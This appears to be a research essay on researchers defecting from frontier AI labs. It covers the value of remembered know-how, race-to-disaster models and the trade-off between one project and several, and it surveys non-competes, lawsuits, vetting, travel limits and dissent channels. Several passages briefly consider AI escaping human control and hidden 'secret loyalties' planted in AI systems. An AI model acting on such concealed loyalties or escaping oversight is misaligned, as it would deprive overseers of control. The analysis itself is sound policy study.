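Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the causes of progress in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their equation relates a model's score y on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to the computing power C that went into training it:

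ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures better methods that spread through the whole field. The developer effect captures whatever lets one company get more from the same computing power, such as secret techniques, better data or engineering skill. The remainder captures anything specific to one model.

To convert an effect into computing power, we divide it by 0.79 and raise 10 to the result. The period effect for the newest models was 0.69, which gives 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much computing power to get the same score.

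Among the best models, computing power accounted for 80–90% of performance. The equation's measure of performance rose by 2.5 between Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. More computing power added 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and company-specific advantages only 0.3, while peculiarities of the two models subtracted 1.3.

These figures probably understate what defectors can take with them. The developer effect is an average over the whole period, so a company's recent discoveries would mostly end up in the remainder, which accounts for 32–47% of the differences between models. Llama 2 was also an odd starting point, because GPT-4 was already on sale and much better. The computing power of the large private models is an outside estimate, though Mertens and colleagues found that scale still dominated when they left those estimates out.

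Company know-how mattered more for small, cheap models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. But Mertens and colleagues count "teacher models", large models whose output helps train smaller ones, as part of that know-how, and someone who leaves a company can't memorize a teacher model.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give founders with little hardware another reason for caution. They trained small language models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much computing power each one saved. Most saved less than half the computing power. The savings also overlapped, so improvements that should together have cut computing needs by a factor of 21.7 cut them by a factor of 7.9. Someone who leaves with five tricks, each worth a factor of 1.5, should therefore not expect to gain the full factor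 of 7.6.

The largest improvement was the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about eightfold at a modest performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, this switch and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the efficiency gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Researchers at Google and DeepMind published both advances, so other developers could learn of them without a defector.

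Suppose a founder has $400 million for a training run and remembers a design that halves the computing power needed. Gundlach and colleagues use the same factor of two for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model is used for each word. The founder can either save $200 million or spend the full $400 million on a run that would otherwise have cost $800 million.

This doesn't put the founder ahead of the old employer, which also knows the design. If the old project spends $2 billion, the founder has a fifth of its effective computing power with the secret and a tenth without it. By the equation above, if the old project's model scored 80%, the rival's would score about 70% with the secret and 64% without. Even with the secret, the founder would need five times the money to match the old project's score.

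### How quickly does the secret go out of date?

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms became 2.1 times as efficient each year from 2012 to 2023, while an earlier study by Ho and colleagues put the figure at 2.83. At those rates, a competitor without a secret that doubles efficiency could wait eight to eleven months and then train an equally good model for the same money. That is an upper limit on the time the secret saves, and the competitor may rediscover it sooner.

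A very large advance may not stay secret any longer than a smaller one. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not explain how it had trained the model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored about as well, and published its method. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that such reasoning was equivalent to up to ten times the usual training compute. At the historical pace, a tenfold gain would take two to three years, but DeepSeek released R1 only about four months after o1. OpenAI had known the method for longer than that, so a defector who left before o1's release could have given a rival a bigger head start.

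*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models smaller developers catching up with the leaders. It concludes that private innovations could slow them a great deal, but that they still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) describes how people who can see the best existing solution can make small improvements to it, while everyone else must beat a solution they can't see. Defectors lose this insider advantage when they leave, and then have to rely on what they remember, which gradually goes out of date.

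What a defector remembers may now go out of date faster. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well 13 of its models predicted unseen computer code after their initial training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the models' prediction error fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

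*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the jump. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the jump may not continue, but an OpenAI researcher who left in 2025 could also have known up to two years of ideas that no released model yet contained. Estimates of how fast secrets spread usually start from published work or released products, so they miss knowledge that a company has not yet used.

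### What changes when AI does the research?

When AI systems do much of a laboratory's research, the laboratory can lose people and keep most of its speed, and a rival can start with fewer people than before. The best evidence on how much AI contributes to a laboratory's research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's reviewers spent eleven weeks at the company and estimated that its models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

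If both figures are right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in pace. A laboratory without that help would advance at about 1.2 times the old pace, and each year it would fall behind by more than eight months of progress at the old pace. A secret worth a twofold gain saves about that much time, but only once.

The estimate is shaky. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Outsiders can't check it well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, METR's reviewers now know things a competitor would want. Cotra (2026) had not seen the redacted parts when writing *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, but thinks Anthropic has already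 passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

A splinter group could still rent public AI models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research. But the group would lose access to any better model its old colleagues use. If companies announce new capabilities three to nine months after developing them, as Daniel Kokotajlo guessed, the AI models it uses for research would always be at least that far out of date. The old employer could also refuse to sell the group access to its public models. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf.

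Public models also can't replace everyone. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Choosing a research direction is similarly hard to check automatically. A group of senior researchers with good judgement and many rented agents may therefore do well, while a group of competent programmers has lost much of its value.

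This makes founding a rival easier to attempt. If each of 50 insiders has a 5% chance of being willing to leave, and a rival needs two of them instead of five, the chance of finding enough rises from 10% to 72%. But the rival may not be more likely to succeed, because agents need computing power and the old project has more of it. Access to the strongest unreleased model could soon matter more than anything a leaver remembers. A rival that stole the model's weights would then be able to use it for research as well as sell it as a product.

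### Racing to the Precipice

So far the harm has been to the old project. Whether a new rival also makes the world less safe depends partly on how the other developers respond. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the standard model of this response. It describes a race to build the first powerful AI, and has four ingredients:

- n is the number of teams.
- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ (mu). A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
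- Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with chance s and causes a disaster with chance 1 − s.
- Enmity, e, measures how much teams mind losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the extra chance brings a gain of εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with chance 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

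s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. More teams mean less caution because each one is less likely to win anyway, and so has less to lose by taking a risk.

The results depend on what the teams know. The table shows the chance of disaster before and after a defection turns two teams into three, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with enmity set at 0.5.

| What each team knows | Skill matters little (µ = 1) | Skill matters a lot (µ = 4) |
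|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% → 33% | 0% → 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% → 63% | 4.7% → 3.1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% → 53% | 12% → 17% |

A third team lowers the risk in one case, when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams can then be careful and still have a good chance of winning, so only weak ones take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. The benefit is small, and with five teams the risk is back up to 4.0%.

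Armstrong and colleagues say that splitting a team could help only in very specific situations, and only if the two halves somehow forgot each other's capabilities. A defection is unlikely to fit that exception, because defectors remember their old project's capability very well, at least at first.

The version in which every team knows the others' capabilities is closer to a defection, and in it the risk of disaster depends on more than the number of teams. The leader sets its safety at the gap between itself and the runner-up, divided by enmity. With a gap of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.8 and the risk is 20%. If a researcher leaves for the runner-up and halves the gap, the risk rises to 60% although there is no new team. If the researcher instead founds a company that comes a distant third, the gap and the risk stay the same. If a bitter quarrel raises enmity to 0.8 and the gap stays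 at 0.4, the risk is 50%.

The model leaves out several things that founders would stress. All its teams care equally about disaster, so no founder can be more careful than the old boss. If we added one, caution would slow that founder's team, which would win only if it had enough skill to make up for the lost speed. The model also treats teams' capabilities as independent, whereas a defector's skill comes largely from the old project. Finally, the race ends when the first AI is built. If the losers go on to build theirs, each further project is another chance of disaster, so the model may understate the harm from an extra team.

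A rival can also do harm without coming close to winning. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, worried about a future in which many people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe version. She thought this most likely if software held back progress more than hardware did, and if organisations could not keep software secret for long. This is less likely at the frontier, where progress depends mainly on computing power. But Mertens and colleagues found that the computing power major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold in about two years, so a defector who could never match the best model might still rebuild a dangerous older one with much less computing power than it originally took.

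### Is one project safer than several?

Armstrong and colleagues would prefer teams to merge. The argument against merging is that a single project could acquire more power than anyone could check. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) calls the question very unclear but tentatively concludes that merging all Western projects would do more harm than good, mainly because of that risk.

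On this view, competitors protect the public partly because their staff understand the technology well enough to recognise misconduct at another company and have a motive to expose it. They would also make it harder for one group to hide a secret loyalty in its AI, meaning a concealed disposition to serve particular people. Competition pushes companies to sell their best systems, which gives the rest of the world some of the same abilities. A lone project could promise all this in its rules, but Forethought doubts anything would make it keep them once it was powerful enough to ignore them.

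Forethought expects less harm from racing than Armstrong and colleagues do, because governments can regulate companies within one country and companies may compete to look responsible. In one small recent example, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's loss data even though it showed competitors where the company stood, and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Twelve days later Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own curve, noting that laboratories rarely share such data. Publishing a graph is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a product, so this is only weak evidence that competitors will copy each other's more burdensome precautions.

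Forethought leaves open whether a single project would keep secrets better than several would. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew very large, it would employ more people who could leak. One reply is that several projects with the same capability are only as secure as the weakest of them. A founder who leaves a well-guarded project to start a less secure one therefore makes the same ideas easier to steal.

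Other critics think Forethought worries too much about people seizing power and too little about AI doing so. They argue that if nobody can control the system, the number of companies that own one matters little. They also object to having more projects build something as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction. Others, however, doubt that a single government project would be competent, and fear that whoever a president put in charge might ignore the danger.

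Much of the dispute depends on how likely a disaster is to begin with, so people who agree about everything a defector will do can still disagree about whether the defector should leave. Suppose a new rival halves a 10% risk that one group uses AI to seize power, but increases the risk that AI escapes human control by a fifth, because of racing. Forethought puts the risk of losing control below 10%. If it starts at 10%, it rises to 12%, and the two risks together fall from 20% to 17%. If it starts at 50%, it rises to 60%, and the total rises from 60% to 65%. With these invented effects, the rival lowers the total risk if the risk of losing control starts below 25%.

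### When does a defection lower the total risk?

A defection is most likely to help when the old project has no competitors, answers to nobody and would not stop for a safety problem. The first competitor then gives outsiders a second group of experts and makes it harder for one person to control the technology. But it may also start a race, whereas the old project could have taken its time alone. A seventh competitor adds little to these benefits or to the risk of a race, unless it is close to the leader.

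A new rival can also help by drawing people and money away from a careless project, which slows it down. But the old project can usually replace both, and investors have given each of the four younger laboratories more than $1 billion without visibly reducing funding for the older ones. The old project may also lose its most cautious people.

A new laboratory that tries a different method, as Ineffable Intelligence does with reinforcement learning, puts less pressure on the leaders while it stays behind. If the method works, the leaders may face an unexpected competitor using a technique whose dangers fewer people have studied. Discovery Loop has only 43 employees, but it could have an outsized effect because it is trying to automate improvements to AI itself. It had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops by December 2026, though Dean does not say how much they achieved.

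A defection is most likely to raise the risk when it brings the second-placed developer level with the first, when the two sides distrust each other, or when the new project guards its models badly. It can also make an agreement to slow down harder to reach. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. OpenAI and Anthropic are already discussing how to measure progress for this purpose. Every additional laboratory near the frontier would have to accept the limits too, and one that refused would give the rest a reason to abandon them. A founder who leaves over safety can reduce this problem by committing in advance to keep to such limits and to stop if a more careful project is ahead. OpenAI made a similar promise in its merge-and-assist clause, and Amodei's experience with it suggests that such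 a commitment would also have to bind the founder's investors.

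## What can a project do to keep its insiders, and at what cost?

A founder's promise to stop if a more careful project is ahead may limit the harm a new rival does, but the old project's leaders would usually prefer that the founder had stayed. Pay and shares help keep people who would leave for money. Companies and governments have also tried contracts, lawsuits, surveillance and limits on travel, and some have given worried staff more say.

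### Non-compete clauses and paid notice

A non-compete clause is a promise not to join or found a competitor for some time after leaving, often a year. Unlike with a non-disclosure agreement, the employer doesn't have to prove that anyone used a secret, so the clause also guards against the use of knowledge that people simply remember. But California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has treated such clauses as void for employees since 1872. Since 2024 its law has also voided clauses signed in other states. The main exception is for people who sell a business, so a company that buys a start-up can bind the founders who sold it but not the engineers it hires afterwards. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationally in 2024, but a Texas court struck down the rule and the agency later dropped its appeal.

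Some of the best evidence on the effects of non-compete clauses comes from Michigan, which banned them in 1905. In 1985 its legislators repealed the ban as part of a large antitrust reform, apparently without noticing, so they cannot have been reacting to a wave of departures. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, used patent records to see when inventors at one company began patenting for another. They compared the change in Michigan with the change over the same years in states that still refused to enforce non-competes, and adjusted for upheavals in the car industry.

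After the repeal, Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in the comparison states. The effect was roughly twice as large for inventors whose skills were specific to their firm and for those who specialised in a narrow technical field. Many AI researchers are specialists of this kind.

An 8% reduction would make little difference to a secretive project. In the earlier example of 50 people who each have a 0.4% chance per year of founding a serious rival, the five-year chance of at least one defection would fall from 63% to 60%, or to 57% if the reduction were twice as large. The Michigan figure probably understates a non-compete's effect on people who signed one, because it averages over all inventors, including those whose employers never asked for one. Patent records also omit anyone who left and never patented again.

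Samila and Sorenson (2011), in *Noncompete Covenants*, studied how the supply of venture capital affected the founding of companies in American metropolitan areas from 1993 to 2002. Because investors may simply follow good start-ups, the study used increases in capital that came from high returns on university endowments, which tend to put more into venture funds after a good year. A given increase raised the number of new firms by 0.8% where courts enforced non-competes and by 2.3% where the law restricted them. It also did more for patents and employment where they were restricted. Non-competes therefore seem to prevent the most start-ups when money is plentiful, as it is in AI. But few of the companies in these data needed nearly as much computing power as a rival AI laboratory does.

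Non-competes can also drive away the people a project most wants. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) found in *Regional Disadvantage?* that after Michigan began enforcing non-competes, more inventors left for states that did not, and the effect was stronger among those whose work was most influential. An AI company that moved to a state with strict enforcement could expect some of its best candidates to stay in California.

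In Britain, courts will enforce a non-compete if it is no wider than the employer reasonably needs. Employers also use "garden leave", a long notice period during which the employee stays at home on full pay and may not work for anyone else. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had bound some British staff for six months and some senior researchers for a year. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who was by then a vice president at Microsoft AI, wrote publicly that DeepMind staff were contacting him in despair about how to escape these terms, and advised people not to sign them. Google said it used non-competes selectively. Microsoft was competing for the same people, so de Freitas was not neutral, but his post shows how such terms can damage an employer's reputation among the researchers it wants to hire.

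A wait of this length can protect much of a lead. In the worked example from the first section, a project was six months from finishing and had a 12-month lead. A researcher who left that day to found a company cut the lead to seven months. If the researcher had to wait six months first, the new company would finish after the existing competitor, and the lead would stay at 12 months. A wait protects less of the lead if the researcher joins the existing competitor. The lead then falls to three months with no wait, six with a six-month wait, and nine with a one-year wait.

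These figures assume that nothing happens while the researcher is at home, but others can use that time to raise money, rent offices or, as David Silver's friend did, register the company. The old employer must also pay a full salary for no work, even to people who had no intention of competing.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI could not use non-competes in California, but until 2024 its exit papers asked people who left to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, which for many was most of what they owned.

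Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, the same week Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI similar powers. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

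The agreements penalized former employees for criticizing OpenAI but not for joining a competitor. Leike could join Anthropic two weeks after resigning without breaking such an agreement, as long as he didn't criticize OpenAI. OpenAI also couldn't safely have made vested equity conditional on not competing, because California's Supreme Court held in 1965 that an employer may not cancel a pension when a former employee joins a competitor.

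Even as a way to keep people quiet, the threat worked least well on those with the most to say. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. Someone who cared mainly about money would have signed. When the terms became public, they also gave people who already doubted OpenAI's leaders another reason to distrust them. One insider told Vox that safety-minded staff had lost trust in Altman bit by bit.

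After the withdrawal, people who leave still give up shares that have not vested. This smaller penalty is easier to accept because everyone knows about it when they take the job.

### What trade-secret cases can reach

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, tried to build a rival while he still worked there. In 2022 and 2023 he copied more than a thousand files about the chips and software that run Google's AI data centres. He pasted their contents into a note-taking program, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This method kept Google's security systems from detecting the copying. Meanwhile he became chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. Google discovered most of the uploads only after it learned that he had presented his own company to investors in Beijing. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him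 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

The prosecutors had records of what Ding copied and when, but xAI has sued with weaker evidence. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok chatbot, alleging that he had copied confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. A judge soon barred him temporarily from working on generative AI for a competitor. By alleging copying, xAI obtained a restriction that California would have voided in a non-compete contract. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the case against Li was separate from the suit against OpenAI and still open in June 2026. Li denies wrongdoing, and OpenAI says he never worked for the company.

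In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, first alleging that several departing employees had taken secrets, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that version in February 2026. The company then rewrote its complaint around a talk Li had given during OpenAI's hiring process. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, which Li understood, and so wanted to know how Grok 4 worked. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case for good. She ruled that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Lin wrote that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that any of them could be liable if this were enough for a lawsuit.

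Courts can deal with copied files much more easily than with memories. Copying usually leaves a log, and a judge can compare the copy with the original and order someone to delete it. Copying a thousand files just before resigning also suggests bad intent. None of this applies to a researcher who remembers that a certain training method failed. The old employer would also have to show that the knowledge went beyond the researcher's general skill.

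American law also deliberately protects people who leave with only what they know. Under the federal trade-secret statute of 2016, a judge can restrict someone's new job only on evidence of threatened misuse, "not merely on the information the person knows". Some states favour employers more. In 1995 a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager out of his new job at a competitor for several months, because he could hardly avoid relying on PepsiCo's plans. California's courts reject this argument, known as "inevitable disclosure".

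A lawsuit can therefore stop a theft, but it seldom stops people from leaving for a rival. It can also harm the company that brings it. The other side can demand internal documents, and Musk's case against OpenAI showed how much private email can become public that way. A suit over departing staff also draws attention to the departures. When OpenAI's lawyers asked Judge Lin to dismiss xAI's suit, they wrote that xAI was "hemorrhaging talent".

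### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025.

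ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes how OpenAI traced Alfozan. The company used its own AI models to study the device and put a camera in the room. The camera recorded him coming in and checking behind the television. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors have not said what the recordings were for, but they say a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan to a new AI venture, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). Alfozan allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. His lawyers say he planned to return to California after paternity leave and was about to become an American citizen. He pleaded not guilty in November to the only charge, intercepting oral communications,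 which carries up to five years in prison.

If the prosecutors are right, the unvested stock kept an engineer from leaving, as intended, but it also kept someone with a competitor's offer inside the building for longer. A project that uses money to keep people should not assume that those who stay are loyal.

The charge concerns the device, and prosecutors do not need to prove that anyone used a secret. An executive who attended the same meetings and left for the same venture would not have broken such a law.

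### Vetting and monitoring

A government project could vet and monitor its staff much more closely than a company could. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes what an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project might require. Investigators would examine each applicant's finances and criminal record, interview friends and relatives, and give some people a polygraph test, which can take months or years. The project would then monitor staff continuously for unusual behaviour. The NSA adopted such measures after Edward Snowden's leaks, along with a two-person rule for sensitive work.

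By one measure that AI Frontiers cites, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers (roughly the top 20%) are originally from China, based on where they took their first degree. Investigators might find it impossible to clear many of them, because they can't easily interview relatives and former classmates in China. A project that excluded them all would lose access to nearly half of the top researchers, who would be free to work for its competitors. The United States helped a rival this way when it deported Qian Xuesen.

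Screening also flags many loyal people when disloyal people are rare. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Academies imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A polygraph sensitive enough to catch eight of the ten would also flag about 1,600 loyal people. A project could not dismiss them all, and those who stayed would know that their employer had suspected them.

A more basic weakness of vetting as a defence against defection is that it screens for people who already have something to hide, such as debts, a criminal record or contact with a foreign government. It would miss someone who leaves three years later over a broken promise. Dario Amodei, for example, could have passed a loyalty test on the day he joined OpenAI.

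Monitoring may even make people less loyal. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, gave one student in each pair 120 points and let that student pass some to a partner, who received double. The partner could set a small minimum or leave the choice free. Most students who faced a minimum gave less than they would have if trusted, and many said afterwards that they took it as a sign of distrust. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment and found the same reaction, but it was usually too weak to make control a bad idea overall. Researchers guarding a dangerous technology are also very different from students sharing small sums. Many would expect strict security and might distrust a project without it.

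Much depends on how many people the restrictions cover. Scientists at Los Alamos lived on site, could not discuss their work at dinner and had to report contacts outside their normal circles. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of how to secure model weights, replied that only small groups working directly on the most advanced models would need the strictest protection, because most research does not require direct access to the weights. This limit is sensible for protecting weights, but it does little to stop other staff from leaving with the ideas they know.

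### China's limits on travel

China has gone further, and since early 2026 has required leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) links the policy to fears that Western companies were poaching them. In September Bloomberg reported that the government had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives in AI and chip-making, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese account of Bloomberg's report, stresses that the requirement is not a complete ban and may not apply to every family.

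New exit rules also took effect on 15 September, letting officials stop people from leaving the country if they break export or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that such offences can be vaguely defined (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Outsiders won't know how far the rules reach until officials begin to use them.

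When the Chinese government limited travel, it had in mind Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese AI company Manus, which it later ordered Meta to undo. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни* (2026) reports Bloomberg's judgement that travel limits may push ambitious specialists to choose early in their careers between staying in China and moving abroad. If so, the policy would keep the established researchers it covers but lose some of the younger ones who would have replaced them. It also doesn't stop a researcher from founding a rival within China, which may suit the government but would not help a Chinese company protect its lead.

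### Exit, voice and loyalty

All the measures so far make leaving harder or riskier. The economist Albert Hirschman studied the alternative in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a declining organisation can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes people try voice before leaving.

Hirschman began by asking why Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. He concluded that competition had made things worse, because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, switched to lorries. The railway could keep running without their business because the government covered its losses.

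An AI project can lose its critics in the same way. If the staff most worried about safety leave first, the rest have less reason to object, and the next worried person has fewer allies. Investors can cover the loss, much as Nigeria's government did. Kokotajlo estimated that about half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024, which fits this pattern.

A project may still have reason to let people leave. Managers listen to complaints partly because the people complaining could go elsewhere, so Hirschman thought that voice, or complaining from within, works best when exit is possible but not too easy. Non-competes and travel limits may therefore weaken voice as well as exit, since managers can more easily ignore a researcher who cannot work elsewhere for a year.

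Loyalty gives a project time to correct itself before its critics leave. But loyal people may stay too long because they believe things would be worse without them. Hirschman saw this among American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign over it.

### Formal channels for dissent

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, the proposal for a government project mentioned in the first section, would give technical staff a formal way to object. It distinguishes channels that only report dissent from channels that resolve it, which have to reach a decision. A reporting channel makes sure that leaders hear an objection but hardly obliges them to respond.

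The proposal's main model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where an employee who thinks a reactor is unsafe can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel of three reviews it, ideally people with relevant expertise from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal the panel's decision. In an AGI project, internal auditors could sit on the panel, and a surrogate could present the case to keep the objector anonymous. Fear of retaliation has often kept people from using such channels, and agencies have occasionally retaliated despite their own rules. In a very small team, though, colleagues would probably guess who had raised a technical objection.

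Staff who saw signs of extreme danger, including junior engineers, could also order an immediate pause in a training run through a single contact person. To keep the run paused, they would have to justify it to the compliance and risk teams within the hour, and the project's board would make the final decision. Toyota similarly lets any production-line worker pull a cord to stop the line. Because a saboteur could misuse the power to pause training, the proposal requires senior approval for any pause of more than an hour. For the same reason, it includes a weaker alternative in which staff can only request a pause.

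A dissent channel is most useful for technical disagreements, because a panel can look at evidence and decide. It is much less useful to someone who thinks the project's leaders are dishonest, especially if those leaders choose the panel. In Amodei's dispute with Altman over the Microsoft deal, a panel could have confirmed what the contract said, but Amodei would still have had to work for Altman. A channel for this kind of dispute would need some decisions to be made by people the chief executive cannot replace.

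### The staff campaigns of 2026

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes less formal ways in which researchers at the leading companies have pressed their employers over safety and politics. More than 1,000 people backed a petition called "pacing the frontier". Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some OpenAI researchers had criticised. Staff also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California.

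These researchers have influence because they are hard to replace. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep the best researchers. This fits Hirschman's view that the possibility of exit makes voice effective. But the campaigns may deserve only part of the credit. OpenAI says its policies follow from what it sees in its own technology, and people close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to safety incidents and public anger about AI.

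Companies will accept only so much. OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers the day before Curi's article appeared, and whether or not the dismissals were justified, other staff could see that they might lose their jobs for dealing with outsiders. At Anthropic, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who had stayed endorsed his concerns. His resignation gave the remaining critics something to unite around, whereas we would have expected it to weaken them, based on Hirschman's account of the railways.

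Letting staff voice objections also has drawbacks for the project. Officials in Washington complained to Curi that the companies kept changing their positions, and one person close to the administration said that OpenAI's researchers had "neutered" the company. Staff at a project that hides its existence also can't campaign publicly, so they would have to rely on whatever channels management gave them.

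### Does being heard keep people from leaving?

Nobody has measured this at AI companies, and the best evidence comes from workplaces that have little in common with them. *Employee Voice and Employee Retention* (Spencer, 1986) found that among 111 American hospitals, those with more ways for nurses to raise problems kept more of their nurses. Those hospitals may also have been better employers in other respects, so the procedures for raising problems may explain only part of the difference.

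Speaking up can also come before leaving. In *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?*, McClean, Burris and Detert (2013) studied restaurants and found that more speaking up by staff went with more departures only where managers were unwilling or unable to change things. Asking for complaints and then ignoring them may therefore be worse than not asking.

OpenAI's history fits the second pattern better. The Amodei group tried persuasion for a long time before leaving. Sutskever helped the board remove Altman, which is about as far as voice can go inside a company, and left within six months of Altman's return. Leike left after the dispute over the computing power promised to his team. All of them had been heard, but they left when they concluded that nothing would change or that they could not trust the person who promised change.

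A dissent channel will probably prevent some departures if the project's leaders are prepared to lose some of the arguments. But the evidence from AI projects is incomplete, because researchers who stayed after winning an argument are rarely reported in the news.

### What whistleblower laws protect

Governments have limited how far a contract can silence insiders. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the largest AI models from using rules or contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, and may report it to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can investigate. The law also covers reports that the developer has broken SB 53. Large developers must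 provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

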